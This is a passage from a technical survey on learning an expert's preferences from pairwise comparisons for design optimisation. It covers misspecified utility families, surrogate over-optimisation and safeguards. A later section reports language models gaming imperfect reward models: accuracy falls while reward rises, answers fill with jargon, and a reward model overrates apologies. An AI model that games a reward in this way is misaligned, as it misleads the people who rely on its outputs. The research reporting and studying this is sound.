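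In studies with real participants, people without data from earlier users needed 9.54 rounds on average to reach a look they liked. The average fell to 7.41 with data from other themes and to 5.86 with data from the same theme, such as "warm". In a virtual-reality lighting task, earlier data cut the average from 6.85 to 4.05. Reuse thus saved about a fifth to two-fifths of the rounds, but people still had to answer questions. An engineer could likewise reuse a utility learned for an earlier product, and use a few new comparisons to decide how far to trust it.

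In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) use a simulated passenger to get a rough estimate of the utility before involving the real one. A real passenger who compares driving styles has to sit through the bad ones, and the researchers found that tuning more than three parameters this way took an impractical number of trials. They built the simulated passenger from recordings of human drivers, and it picks whichever style is closer to the recorded driving.

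The program gives the real passenger's answers more weight because it assumes the virtual passenger's answers contain more error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for the real passenger and 2.5 for the virtual one. Under the probit formula, a real answer then favours "better by one unit" over "worse by one unit" at odds of about 12 to 1, and a virtual answer at odds of only 1.6 to 1. Six virtual answers would still outweigh one real answer, so the researchers keep only the pairs in which the virtual passenger sees the largest differences.

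In simulation, this approach found a preferred style faster and tried fewer unsuitable styles. The same weighting would also suit an archive of old comparisons that an engineer only partly trusts.

### Language models that answer for the expert

A language model can use an expert's written remarks to judge designs the expert has never seen. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) collects free-form messages from the expert during a search. A language model uses them to predict which of two outcomes the expert would prefer, and a Gaussian process learns from up to 64 of these predictions per round. Comparisons worked better than having the language model score each outcome.

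On average over ten test problems, one message per round did as well as 8 to 16 exact comparisons. This is plausible because an expert can state directions, thresholds and priorities in a message, the same kind of knowledge that helped Khan and colleagues' informed curves. The advantage was greatest early in the search and shrank as the comparisons accumulated. But another language model played the expert, working from a written description of the true utility. A real expert has no such description, so the tests probably overstate how much a message conveys.

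*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used rankings by real people. The tasks were choosing flights, headphones and a university exam timetable, with 77 to 4,938 options. For each task, one person wrote down their priorities and then ranked the 11 to 16 items they considered most relevant. A language model was given the written priorities but not the rankings. In one version, it proposed weights for a linear utility and revised them after being shown the option that scored best. In the other, it ran a tournament, picking winners from small random groups and then choosing among them.

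Both versions generally did better than random choice, equal weights or asking the model to rank everything at once. The tournament version was more reliable than the linear one, which performed poorly with strict requirements such as a maximum price. The linear version improved significantly when the researchers removed these requirements from the headphones task.

The researchers also gave the written priorities to four other people. Some chose an option the original person had ranked very highly, but many chose one that wasn't on that person's list. The written priorities evidently left out part of what mattered. Both studies relied on older models, such as Llama 3.3. A current model would probably interpret the same text better, but it still couldn't recover a preference the expert never wrote down.

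A language model can also misinterpret what a user asks for. *ParetoChat*, which turns a user's requests into settings for an optimiser, needed fewer trial solutions than established interactive methods in simulations, but its results were less consistent in quality. Extra rounds improved them. On real courier assignments, it sometimes translated a request into the wrong settings. A language model is therefore more useful for preparing a session, or for extending its results, than for replacing the expert's final check.

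### When a second session is worth its cost

The answer depends on what a new design costs compared with a new question. Erarslan, Päiväkumpu and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, count the two costs separately, as c_p for producing a design and c_e for one comparison. They tested three ways of using the same budget:

| In each round | Cost | Works best when |
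|---|---|---|
| Compare two new designs | 2c_p + c_e | Questions cost much more than designs |
| Compare one new design with the previous one | c_p + c_e | The costs are similar |
| Compare one new design with five earlier ones | c_p + 5c_e | Designs cost much more than questions |

If a crash simulation takes an hour and a comparison takes ten seconds, evaluating one design takes as long as asking 360 questions, so there is little reason to save questions. But these formulas leave out the fixed effort of bringing the expert back for each session, which favours a few sessions with many questions each.

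One of the researchers' applications, a food-processing experiment, can't use an archive because the expert had to judge each sample while it was still warm. Learning a utility function once works only if the recorded measurements contain everything the expert needs to judge a design.

An engineer can estimate the value of another question before calling the expert. Suppose the program has now evaluated all four of the earlier designs, P, Q, R and S. If θ = 0.8 and θ = 0.2 are equally likely, the best single choice is R, with an expected utility of 0.60. Asking the expert to compare P and S would raise this to 0.72. If previous answers had already made θ = 0.8 95% probable, the program would choose P, with an expected utility of 0.716, and the same question would raise it only to 0.738. The gain of 0.12 in the first case justifies a short call to the expert, but the gain of 0.022 in the second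 may not.

This estimate depends on the posterior, so it can't show whether the expert's preferences have changed or the function family is wrong. A short check can detect some of these problems. The engineer chooses ten pairs of newly found designs that almost all the sampled utilities rank the same way, and asks the expert to compare the designs in each pair. This takes about two minutes at the speeds in Lin and colleagues' pilot studies, and the expert could do it while checking the final design. If the utilities are right and the expert makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, the expert would disagree with them on four or more pairs in only about 1% of such checks. That many disagreements would be a good reason to hold a second session before building anything.

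## When the expert's real utility is not in the family

More comparisons improve the surrogate only as far as its function family allows. The family is misspecified when none of its members equals the expert's true utility. For example, an expert might judge mounting brackets by strength, y₁, and lightness, y₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and place little value on strength unless the part is also light. The utility e = y₁y₂ describes this judgement. Raising strength from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.48 to the utility when lightness is 0.8, but only 0.12 when it is 0.2. In an additive surrogate, the same increase in strength adds the same amount at every lightness, so no additive surrogate equals e.

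### When a sum is still enough

As in the ZDT3 test, adding the logarithms of two positive factors gives the same ranking as multiplying the factors. For example, the brackets (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) score 0.24 and 0.25 as products, and −1.43 and −1.39 as sums of logarithms, so the balanced bracket ranks higher both times. A plain sum gives 1.1 and 1.0, which reverses the order, so the curves have to bend. A bounded curve with a power well below 1 has nearly the right shape, except close to zero.

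A sum of products is harder to match with a sum of curves. Suppose the expert also cares about low cost, y₃, and e = 0.5y₁y₂ + 0.5y₃. Two brackets are equally light. The stronger one scores 0.8 for strength and 0.3 for low cost, and the cheaper one scores 0.3 and 0.6. If their lightness is 0.9, the expert prefers the stronger bracket, by 0.51 to 0.435. If it is 0.3, the expert prefers the cheaper one, by 0.345 to 0.27. No sum of curves can reproduce both preferences, because the lightness term is the same for both brackets and cancels, as the pillar's velocity did in the earlier car example.

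This expert violates preferential independence, which requires that the choice between two designs never depends on the level of any objective on which they are equal. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) cites Gérard Debreu's 1959 theorem that an additive utility can represent a ranking if and only if this condition holds for every group of objectives.

With only two objectives, the ranking must also satisfy double cancellation, a condition that *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) uses in a study of people who care about each other's interests. If (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, x). With an additive utility, this follows from adding the two inequalities, because the terms for b and y cancel.

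Preferential independence rarely holds in practice, according to the auction paper. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, give the example of a school that values science. If two students both scored 40 in mathematics, the school may prefer the one who is better at physics, but if both scored 80, it may prefer the one who is better at languages. A violation this clear is easy to find by asking the expert, though, and a slight one may change the order of only a few close pairs, which an engineer can accept.

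### Where the fit settles

Even when the family is wrong, the program finds a best fit, and statistical theory identifies the function that this fit approaches as data accumulate. Lecture notes from Stanford derive it in one line:

average log-likelihood of g = constant − D(expert, g)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the answer probabilities under g are from the expert's real ones and is zero when they agree. The constant doesn't depend on g, so maximising the likelihood minimises D. The notes cite Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) for the exact conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) that the posterior also concentrates near the member of the family with the smallest divergence.

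For pairwise comparisons, the result depends on which pairs the expert compared. Suppose the expert prefers y to y′ with probability p, and g predicts q. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that fitting the logistic model minimises the average of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

over the compared pairs, each weighted by how often it occurs. With p = 0.9, a prediction of 0.7 contributes 0.12 and a prediction of 0.5 contributes 0.37. A pair that never occurs contributes nothing, however badly g ranks it. If the model can match the expert's probabilities for every pair, the weighting doesn't change the final result, because one function makes every contribution zero. If it can't, the program accepts errors on rare pairs to avoid errors on common ones.

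The brackets with e = y₁y₂ show how much this can matter when the surrogate is linear. Near (0.8, 0.2), a small change in strength alters the product by 0.2 times that change, and a small change in lightness by 0.8 times. Comparisons there therefore suggest weights on strength and lightness in the ratio 0.2 to 0.8, while comparisons near (0.2, 0.8) suggest 0.8 to 0.2. The table assumes that the expert makes no mistakes and that the brackets in each pair are close together and differ in a random direction.

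| Source of the comparisons | Fitted weights (strength, lightness) | Pairs misranked near (0.8, 0.2) | Pairs misranked near (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (0.8, 0.2) | 0.2, 0.8 | 0% | 34% |
| Near (0.2, 0.8) | 0.8, 0.2 | 34% | 0% |
| Half from each area | 0.5, 0.5 | 17% | 17% |

If an engineer's past brackets were all strong and heavy, the program would learn from comparisons of them that lightness is four times as important as strength. It would then apply this to a new bracket that is light and weak, where strength matters more. Learning from both kinds of bracket together produces a compromise that is wrong for both. The program also cannot represent the reason it misranks 17% of the pairs, so it treats the expert's answers on those pairs as mistakes, although the expert made none.

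The choice of pairs matters even when the designs stay the same. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) examines training a model by comparing the best option in a batch with either a random one or the worst. Both methods use the same loss and differ only in which pairs occur, and the resulting function depends on the family. An engineer who asks the expert only for the best and worst of each batch may therefore get a different surrogate from one who asks for a full ranking.

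### Why the posterior narrows around a wrong function

Small differences in fit add up over many answers. Suppose one function in the family has a divergence 0.01 higher than the best member's. Its probability relative to the best member's typically falls to about 64% of its starting value after 45 independent comparisons, and to about 1/200,000 of it after 1,225. The true utility's probability stays at zero throughout because the prior gave it none.

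With many comparisons, the sampled utilities therefore agree with each other, but they can all be wrong about the same pairs, so their agreement does not show that they are accurate. In the bracket example, nearly all of them would have weights close to 0.2 and 0.8.

The posterior can be too narrow or too wide even as a description of the uncertainty about the best member of the family. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, give the example of estimating an average while assuming that the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the 95% interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. If it is below 1, the interval is too wide.

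Khan and colleagues sample the posterior partly because they expect the expert's utility to lie outside their family of functions. Sampling helps when there are few comparisons, and the averaged utility can have curves that no single member of the family has, such as a gradual bend produced by many different thresholds. However, an average of additive utilities is also additive, so it can't represent an interaction between objectives. The average also loses its extra curve shapes as the posterior narrows.

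In the benchmark tests, averaging had a large advantage with ten examples and almost none with fifty. That pattern fits this explanation but also fits ordinary overfitting. The true utility was outside the family in all four problems, so the tests can't separate the two causes.

### Several patterns in one set of answers

Sometimes no single utility in any family can represent the answers. An expert may put cost first on some days and safety first on others, or several experts with different priorities may have contributed to one archive. If each priority accounts for half of the answers, a cheap car and a safe car each win half of the comparisons between them. A single utility fitted to these answers then scores the two cars equally, although every answer reflected a clear preference.

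*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* assigns each answer to one of K patterns, which it calls archetypes. Pattern k has its own weights and occurs with frequency η_k. If d_k is the gap in utility between two outcomes under pattern k, the probability of preferring the outcome y to y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = η₁Φ(d₁/(√2σ)) + … + η_KΦ(d_K/(√2σ))

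The program learns the frequencies and weights together. It starts with more patterns than it should need, and the prior pushes the frequencies of those it doesn't need towards zero.

One test used 10,000 simulated process designs for producing PET plastic, with seven objectives. No real people took part, and the simulated answers followed an economic pattern 40% of the time, an environmental one 35% and a health-oriented one 25%. The program's estimates settled near these frequencies after about 20 rounds, though they slightly underestimated the rarest pattern. In the paper's main comparison, the mixture had a regret of 0.282, compared with 0.697 for a method that assumes a single utility. The single-utility method did better when the simulated expert had only one pattern, but the mixture remained competitive.

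The program searches for the design with the highest average utility across the patterns. This suits a product for a mixed group of customers, but an engineer whose next product calls for one pattern has to specify which one. The eight conflicting rules in the pinch-detection project may have justified a model with several patterns.

The same paper also tested a program that assumed Chebyshev utilities when the simulated expert used weighted sums, and the results were almost as good as with the right formula. One likely reason is that the program kept asking about designs the search had just found, so the compared pairs came from the area that mattered, where even a wrong formula can fit well. Using pairs from an archive of past designs doesn't offer this protection.

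### Designs the expert cannot compare

An expert may also refuse to choose between a light car with a high force on the passenger and a heavy car with a low force. This differs from calling the cars equal. If they were equal, taking one kilogram off the light car would make it better, but an expert who finds them incomparable will probably still refuse to choose.

In a 2025 master's thesis, Bianconi's *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, the expert has four possible answers: better, worse, equal and incomparable. The program learns several utilities at once. Let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps between two designs under two of these utilities. One of Bianconi's models gives each answer a score:

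- **Better:** (d₁ + d₂)/√2
- **Worse:** −(d₁ + d₂)/√2
- **Incomparable:** √2 times the standard deviation of d₁ and d₂
- **Equal:** a constant K, which the program learns

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With K = 1 and gaps of 3 and 3, the probability of "better" is 95%. With gaps of 3 and −3, the probability of "incomparable" is 94%.

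This flexibility makes the fit harder to compute. The probability of "incomparable" must be low when the designs are alike and high when the two utilities disagree strongly in either direction, so the penalty for that answer peaks in the middle and falls on both sides. Bianconi proves that no model with the desired properties can have a convex loss, the bowl shape that guarantees an optimiser will find the best fit. In tests, all with simulated experts, ten repeated fits to 44,850 pairs still ended at almost the same loss. A simplified model with a convex loss failed to reproduce the answers of the other models.

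The result is several utilities instead of one, so the optimiser has no single number to maximise. The engineer can offer the expert a short list of options, or ask for a rule that settles such cases. Forcing the expert to answer during elicitation hides the problem, because the program will record the answer as a preference even though it may be nearly random.

### Changing circumstances and changing minds

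A utility can be stable and still depend on something that the outcomes don't include. Wang, Shi and Jones (2025), in *Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the heating of a simulated building over two months. Each day, a simulated occupant compared that day with the one before. One part of the occupant's discomfort was lowest when the building was 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, so for that part the ideal indoor temperature was 21°C when it was 1°C outside and 25°C when it was 5°C outside.

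A learner without weather data averaged over such days, and in several of eight runs it did worse than the standard controller. Adding the outdoor temperature as an input let the learner improve on the standard controller by up to 23%. For an occupant who cared only about cost, both learners did about equally well, with savings of up to 18.6%, so context is worth recording only if it changes the expert's answers.

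To fix this, an engineer has to let the weights or curves change with the context. Adding the context as another term in the sum doesn't work, because both designs in a comparison share the same context and its term cancels. If each context has its own additive utility, preferential independence only needs to hold within each context, a condition that *CP-nets* (2011), a paper on representing conditional preferences, calls conditional preferential independence. But separate utilities divide the data. Fifty designs spread evenly over five markets give 45 comparisons per market, or 225 in total, instead of the 1,225 possible among all fifty.

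Preferences that form during questioning are harder to model, because the early and late answers follow different utilities and the program has no data on when the change happened. The engineer can test for this by repeating ten early comparisons at the end of the session. An expert who errs independently 10% of the time will contradict about two of their earlier answers on average, and five or more only about 2% of the time. With five or more contradictions, the later answers are probably the better guide, since the expert gave them after thinking about more of the trade-offs.

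### Adding the missing interaction

If the expert has a stable utility and the family is too narrow, the remedy is a richer family. The generalised additive model, which Peter Fishburn proposed in 1967, adds terms for groups of objectives:

U(y) = sum of u_S(y_S) over chosen groups S

Here y_S lists the results for the objectives in group S, which can contain one, two or more objectives. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) shows when pairs are enough for three objectives. If strength and cost don't interact once lightness is fixed, the utility splits into f(strength, lightness) + h(cost, lightness).

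With nine objectives, a product term for every pair would add 36 weights to the 27 numbers that the bounded curves already need. An engineer rarely has to add them all, because coarse knowledge can include which objectives interact. For example, "strength is worth little unless the part is also light" requires only one product, u₁u₂, and one new weight. If the statement is false, fitting to the comparisons can reduce that weight to nearly zero.

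Interactions between objectives make the learned function harder to read. Grabisch and Labreuche show that the same utility can be split into terms in many ways. In one of their examples, the utility rises with every objective, but a standard way of splitting it produces the term −min(x₁, x₂), which falls. An expert who saw only that term would think the program had learned that lower values are better. They prove that a utility whose terms each involve one or two objectives can always be written so that every term rises, provided that each objective takes a limited number of values and higher is always better. Writing it this way also reduces the number of constraints needed to keep the utility monotonic, from exponential to quadratic in the number of objectives.

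Monotonic neural networks and kernel methods are a reasonable choice when the engineer suspects that some objectives interact but does not know which, because they can learn interactions that were not specified in advance. Neither helps if the expert's answers follow several utilities or depend on unrecorded context.

### Finding out before the search

The quickest check is to ask the expert to make the same choice twice, changing the value of an objective that both options share. For the brackets, the expert would choose between the stronger and the cheaper one, first with both light and then with both heavy. A reversal suggests an interaction. Since an expert who errs 10% of the time could reverse a clear choice by accident in 18% of such tests, the engineer should confirm any reversal with two or three similar pairs.

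The engineer can test the whole surrogate on held-out comparisons, but should hold out designs and not just pairs, because the remaining pairs in a ranking often imply the missing ones. Setting aside ten of fifty designs leaves 780 pairs for training and 45 pairs in which both designs are new. If the expert errs 10% of the time, even the true utility would match only about 90% of new answers. An additive surrogate that matches 75% of both the training pairs and the new ones is probably too simple, especially if a flexible model does clearly better. If both models do badly, inconsistent answers or a missing measurement are more likely causes.

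Testing on designs held out at random can't detect errors outside the areas covered by the training data. In the bracket example, a surrogate trained near (0.8, 0.2) would score almost perfectly on such a test but still misrank a third of the pairs near (0.2, 0.8). Holding out an entire product variant is a harder and more useful test.

Showing the expert the fitted curves, as Khan and colleagues recommend, can reveal a wrong direction or threshold but not a missing interaction, because each curve may look sensible on its own. To check for one, the engineer can fit the strength curve twice, once to comparisons between light brackets and once to comparisons between heavy ones, and show the expert both. Each curve should be plotted relative to the weight of another objective, such as cost, so that the two are comparable. If the curves differ and the expert says they should, the surrogate needs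 an interaction term.

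## Why a surrogate that ranks well can still choose badly

An engineer can test a surrogate by checking how many of the expert's comparisons it reproduces. But the search returns only the design with the highest score, which may be unlike any design the expert has compared. A surrogate can therefore rank every past design correctly and still give its highest score to one of the worst designs available.

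### Five past designs and three functions

Suppose a design has two objectives, y₁ and y₂, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better, and the expert's true utility is y₁y₂. Physical limits cap y₂ at 1 − √y₁. The table shows five past designs with their true utility and their scores under two possible surrogates.

| Past design (y₁, y₂) | Product (true utility) | Equal-weight sum | Smaller of the two values |
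|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.10) | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| (0.10, 0.20) | 0.020 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| (0.20, 0.30) | 0.060 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| (0.30, 0.35) | 0.105 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| (0.40, 0.33) | 0.132 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

The scores rise down every column, so all three functions order all ten pairs the same way, and both surrogates have a Kendall's tau of 1. But the results differ when a search maximises each function over everything attainable.

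| Function maximised | Outcome chosen | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Product | (0.444, 0.333) | 0.148 |
| Smaller value | (0.382, 0.382) | 0.146 |
| Equal-weight sum | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 0 |

The smaller value, a Chebyshev utility with equal weights, loses almost nothing. The sum leads to a design the expert considers worthless and worse than all five past designs. Along the front, the sum is lowest at (0.25, 0.5), where it equals 0.75, and it rises to 1 at both ends. The search therefore moves away from the balanced designs the expert wants.

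In nine of the ten pairs, one design dominates the other, so any function that rises with both objectives ranks those pairs correctly. Only the comparison of (0.40, 0.33) with (0.30, 0.35) involves a trade-off, and there the expert would give up 0.02 of y₂ to gain 0.1 of y₁. A weighted sum reproduces this preference whenever y₁ has more than a sixth of the total weight. Every such sum has its maximum at a corner, so learning the weights more precisely would not help.

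### Ranking accuracy and regret

Kendall's tau weights every pair equally, but regret depends only on the design that the search returns. Suppose a surrogate ranks 10,000 designs perfectly but gives the top score to an additional design that is actually the worst. It misorders 10,000 of about 50 million pairs, so its tau is 0.9996, yet the search returns the worst design. A low average error on comparisons therefore can't guarantee low regret unless the engineer also knows where the errors are.

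A surrogate that ranks poorly can also choose well, because errors among mediocre designs do no harm if the search never picks one. In Khan and colleagues' tests, a surrogate that ranked cars barely better than chance still led to nearly the best car, while more accurate rankings on the water problem led to poor designs.

### How a search finds the errors

A surrogate's score for a design is the true utility plus an error, so a search for the highest score favours designs with a large positive error as well as those with a high true utility. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every design is harmless. Errors that vary between designs do the damage, and the more designs the program searches, the more likely it is to find one with a large error.

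A surrogate's errors are usually largest where it has to extrapolate. Suppose the true utilities of the attainable designs have a standard deviation of 0.1. The surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for a thousand designs that resemble past examples and 0.2 for another thousand that are unfamiliar. If the utilities and errors are all independent and normally distributed, the typical result is as follows.

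| | Familiar designs | Unfamiliar designs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest surrogate score, above the average design | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| True utility of that design, above the average design | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The search picks the unfamiliar design because its score is twice as high as the familiar one's. Four-fifths of the unfamiliar design's apparent advantage is error, and choosing it gains only half as much true utility as choosing the familiar one would have.

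Averaging over a correct posterior would remove this bias by pulling the scores of unfamiliar designs most of the way back to the average. In the five-design example, however, the average of several weighted sums is another weighted sum, so maximising it leads to a corner again.

### What a fixed set of comparisons can guarantee

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove how far an optimiser can rely on comparisons collected beforehand. They assume that the true utility is θ·φ(y), where φ(y) lists d known features of the outcome and θ lists their unknown coefficients. The expert answers according to the logistic formula. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ predicts a gap in utility for each compared pair. If the comparisons vary every feature, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

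root-mean-square error of the predicted gaps ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

Here n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. γ is small when the largest possible gap in utility is wide, because answers that are almost certain carry little information. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

However, the bound covers only the average error over the pairs that the expert compared. Suppose 96 of 100 pairs differ by one unit of weight and the other four by one unit of noise. If a and b are the errors in the two coefficients and the bound is 0.2, then

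0.96a² + 0.04b² ≤ 0.04

The error for weight is at most about 0.2, but the error for noise can be as large as 1. A search that finds a much quieter design would rely on the less certain number.

More comparisons don't help if they keep repeating the same pair of designs. Suppose designs P, Q and R have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the program learns a separate utility for each. The expert has compared P with Q thousands of times, but Q with R only once. Under the logistic formula, there is a 27% chance that the expert preferred R by mistake. R has then won its only comparison, so the best fit raises its utility as far as the permitted range allows. If that puts R above P, the search picks R and loses 2, so the expected loss is at least about 0.54, however often the expert compares P with Q. Zhu and colleagues prove that in one problem with four options, choosing by the best fit loses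 at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one.

Their remedy is to judge each design by the lowest utility that is still plausible. The program keeps every θ within the error bound and maximises

estimated advantage over a reference outcome − penalty

The penalty is the largest error that the bound allows for that advantage. The program needs a reference outcome because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the features that appear most often in the data as the reference. In the example with weight and noise, suppose one design has an estimated gain of 0.5 from lower weight and another has an estimated gain of 0.8 from lower noise. After penalties of 0.2 and 1.0, their scores are 0.3 and −0.2, so the program picks the lighter design.

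If the true θ is within the error bound, the regret is at most twice the best design's penalty. This is because the chosen design's true value is at least its pessimistic score, which is at least the best design's pessimistic score. The best design's pessimistic score is below its true value by at most twice its penalty. This guarantee is useful if the comparisons cover the features that make the best design good. Poor coverage of bad designs doesn't matter. If the comparisons don't cover the best design, the same argument guarantees a result close to the best design they do cover.

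In the four-option problem, the loss under the pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions for each sample size. Both methods use the same coefficient estimates, which became more accurate, but only the pessimistic method's choices improved.

These results assume that the features are known and that the function family contains the true utility. Bounded curves with learned thresholds don't fit the linear form, and the paper's bound for curved utilities includes a term that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. In the bound, n is the number of independent answers, so it is still the number of rankings when Zhu and colleagues split rankings into pairs.

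Caution can still help when the family is wrong. In the five-design example, a max-min rule scores each outcome by its lowest value across all weighted sums that give y₁ between a sixth and all of the weight. The rule picks (0.382, 0.382), which has a true utility of 0.146, although each sum on its own picks a corner. The cautious choice works here because the expert happens to like balance. If the true utility had been the equal-weight sum, it would have lost almost a quarter of the attainable value.

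### Over-optimisation in language models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as this optimisation continues, using a larger reward model's scores in place of people's judgements. The larger model's scores first rose and then levelled off or fell.

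Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the gain achievable from such optimisation grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. In their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best gain followed √log M closely. By that rule, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases the gain by only about 40%. The theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. A surrogate that generalises well between designs should learn more from each comparison.

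Accuracy can fall steeply while the reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions with an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.333. On a larger test of 320 questions, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only four wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also became longer and contained more legal jargon. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to overrate answers containing apologies.

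A reward model's ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a language model trained with it will perform. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists eight reward models with accuracy scores from 55.5 to 68.5. All the language models trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the best result. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a negative correlation between accuracy on this benchmark and the improvement in the language model.

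*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank all answers correctly and still lead to slow training if it gives the likely ones almost equal scores, because training then has hardly any slope to follow. A less accurate model that scores those answers further apart can produce faster improvement. An engineer's search could slow down in a similar way if the surrogate is nearly flat over most designs.

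### Minimum levels instead of weights

Weighted sums also miss good compromises when a program learns from comparisons. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained models on two artificial problems with known Pareto fronts. Some models learned from comparisons that followed a single objective, some from comparisons that followed a weighted sum, and some only from pairs where both objectives favoured the same option. All of these models missed large parts of the front. The pairs where both objectives agree contain no trade-offs, like the nine dominance pairs in the five-design example.

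Maximising one objective while setting a minimum for the other came close to the front. In the five-design example, maximising y₁ with y₂ at or above one third gives the expert's best outcome. Any minimum between 0.2 and 0.5 gives a true utility of at least 0.125, whereas every weighted sum gives zero. A rough minimum from the expert would therefore help the search more than precise weights.

The paper's method, MOPO, applies this idea to language models. It maximises people's preferences on a primary objective, such as helpfulness, and sets minimum levels for the others. An estimate from limited data can make a requirement look satisfied when it isn't, so MOPO applies each minimum to a pessimistic estimate. In a test with three objectives, it scored 0.39 for helpfulness and 0.22 for humour, the highest among the methods that balanced all three, but its 0.17 for harmlessness was below a competing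 method's 0.23. Even a perfect method of this kind only finds a point somewhere on the front, and the minimum levels still determine which compromise that is.

### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to ask about real trade-offs before the search starts. In the five-design example, the engineer could ask the expert to compare the past design, (0.40, 0.33), with the hypothetical outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expert would prefer the past design both times. A weighted sum reproduces the first answer only if y₁ gets less than 0.355 of the weight, and the second only if y₁ gets more than 0.626, so these two questions are enough to show that no weighted sum fits.

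With more objectives, the useful pairs are harder to spot. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose difference in features is least covered by earlier comparisons. This choice depends only on which pairs the expert has compared, so the engineer can select all the questions before the session. In the example with 96 comparisons about weight and four about noise, four more about noise would reduce the uncertainty in the noise coefficient by about 29%, while four more about weight would reduce it in the weight coefficient by only 2%.

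During the search, the program can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score, such as a multiple of the standard deviation of the sampled utilities. In the earlier table, the penalty has to exceed about 2.4 standard deviations of the error before the search prefers the familiar design. But this penalty misses errors that all the samples share because they come from one function family. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward models with the same pretraining also make correlated errors. The engineer can fit a second family and compare the two at the proposed design. For example, the sum and the smaller value agree on every past pair, but at a corner the sum is 1 and the smaller value is 0.

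A limit on the distance from past designs also restricts the harm an error can do. If the engineer lets each objective exceed its best past value by at most 0.1, the equal-weight sum leads to (0.5, 0.293), which has a true utility of 0.146 instead of zero. The engineer can widen the limit after the expert has judged the new designs. But the search can't reach excellent designs beyond the limit. The limit also has to use a relevant measure of distance. The legal model lost accuracy while its statistical distance from the starting point was still below 0.01.

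The last safeguard is for the expert to compare the final design with the best past one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check a trained language model against human judgements held out of training, because a high learned reward isn't enough. In the five-design example, the expert's comparison would reveal the error if the final design were either corner. It wouldn't reveal a small loss, because an expert who sees (0.5, 0.293) would prefer it to every past design without knowing that (0.444, 0.333) is slightly better. Showing the expert a few nearby designs would give them a chance to find the better one.

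If the expert rejects the proposed design, the engineer gains a comparison where the surrogate was wrong. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. If the expert keeps rejecting new proposals, the engineer should therefore try a different function family before collecting more comparisons.
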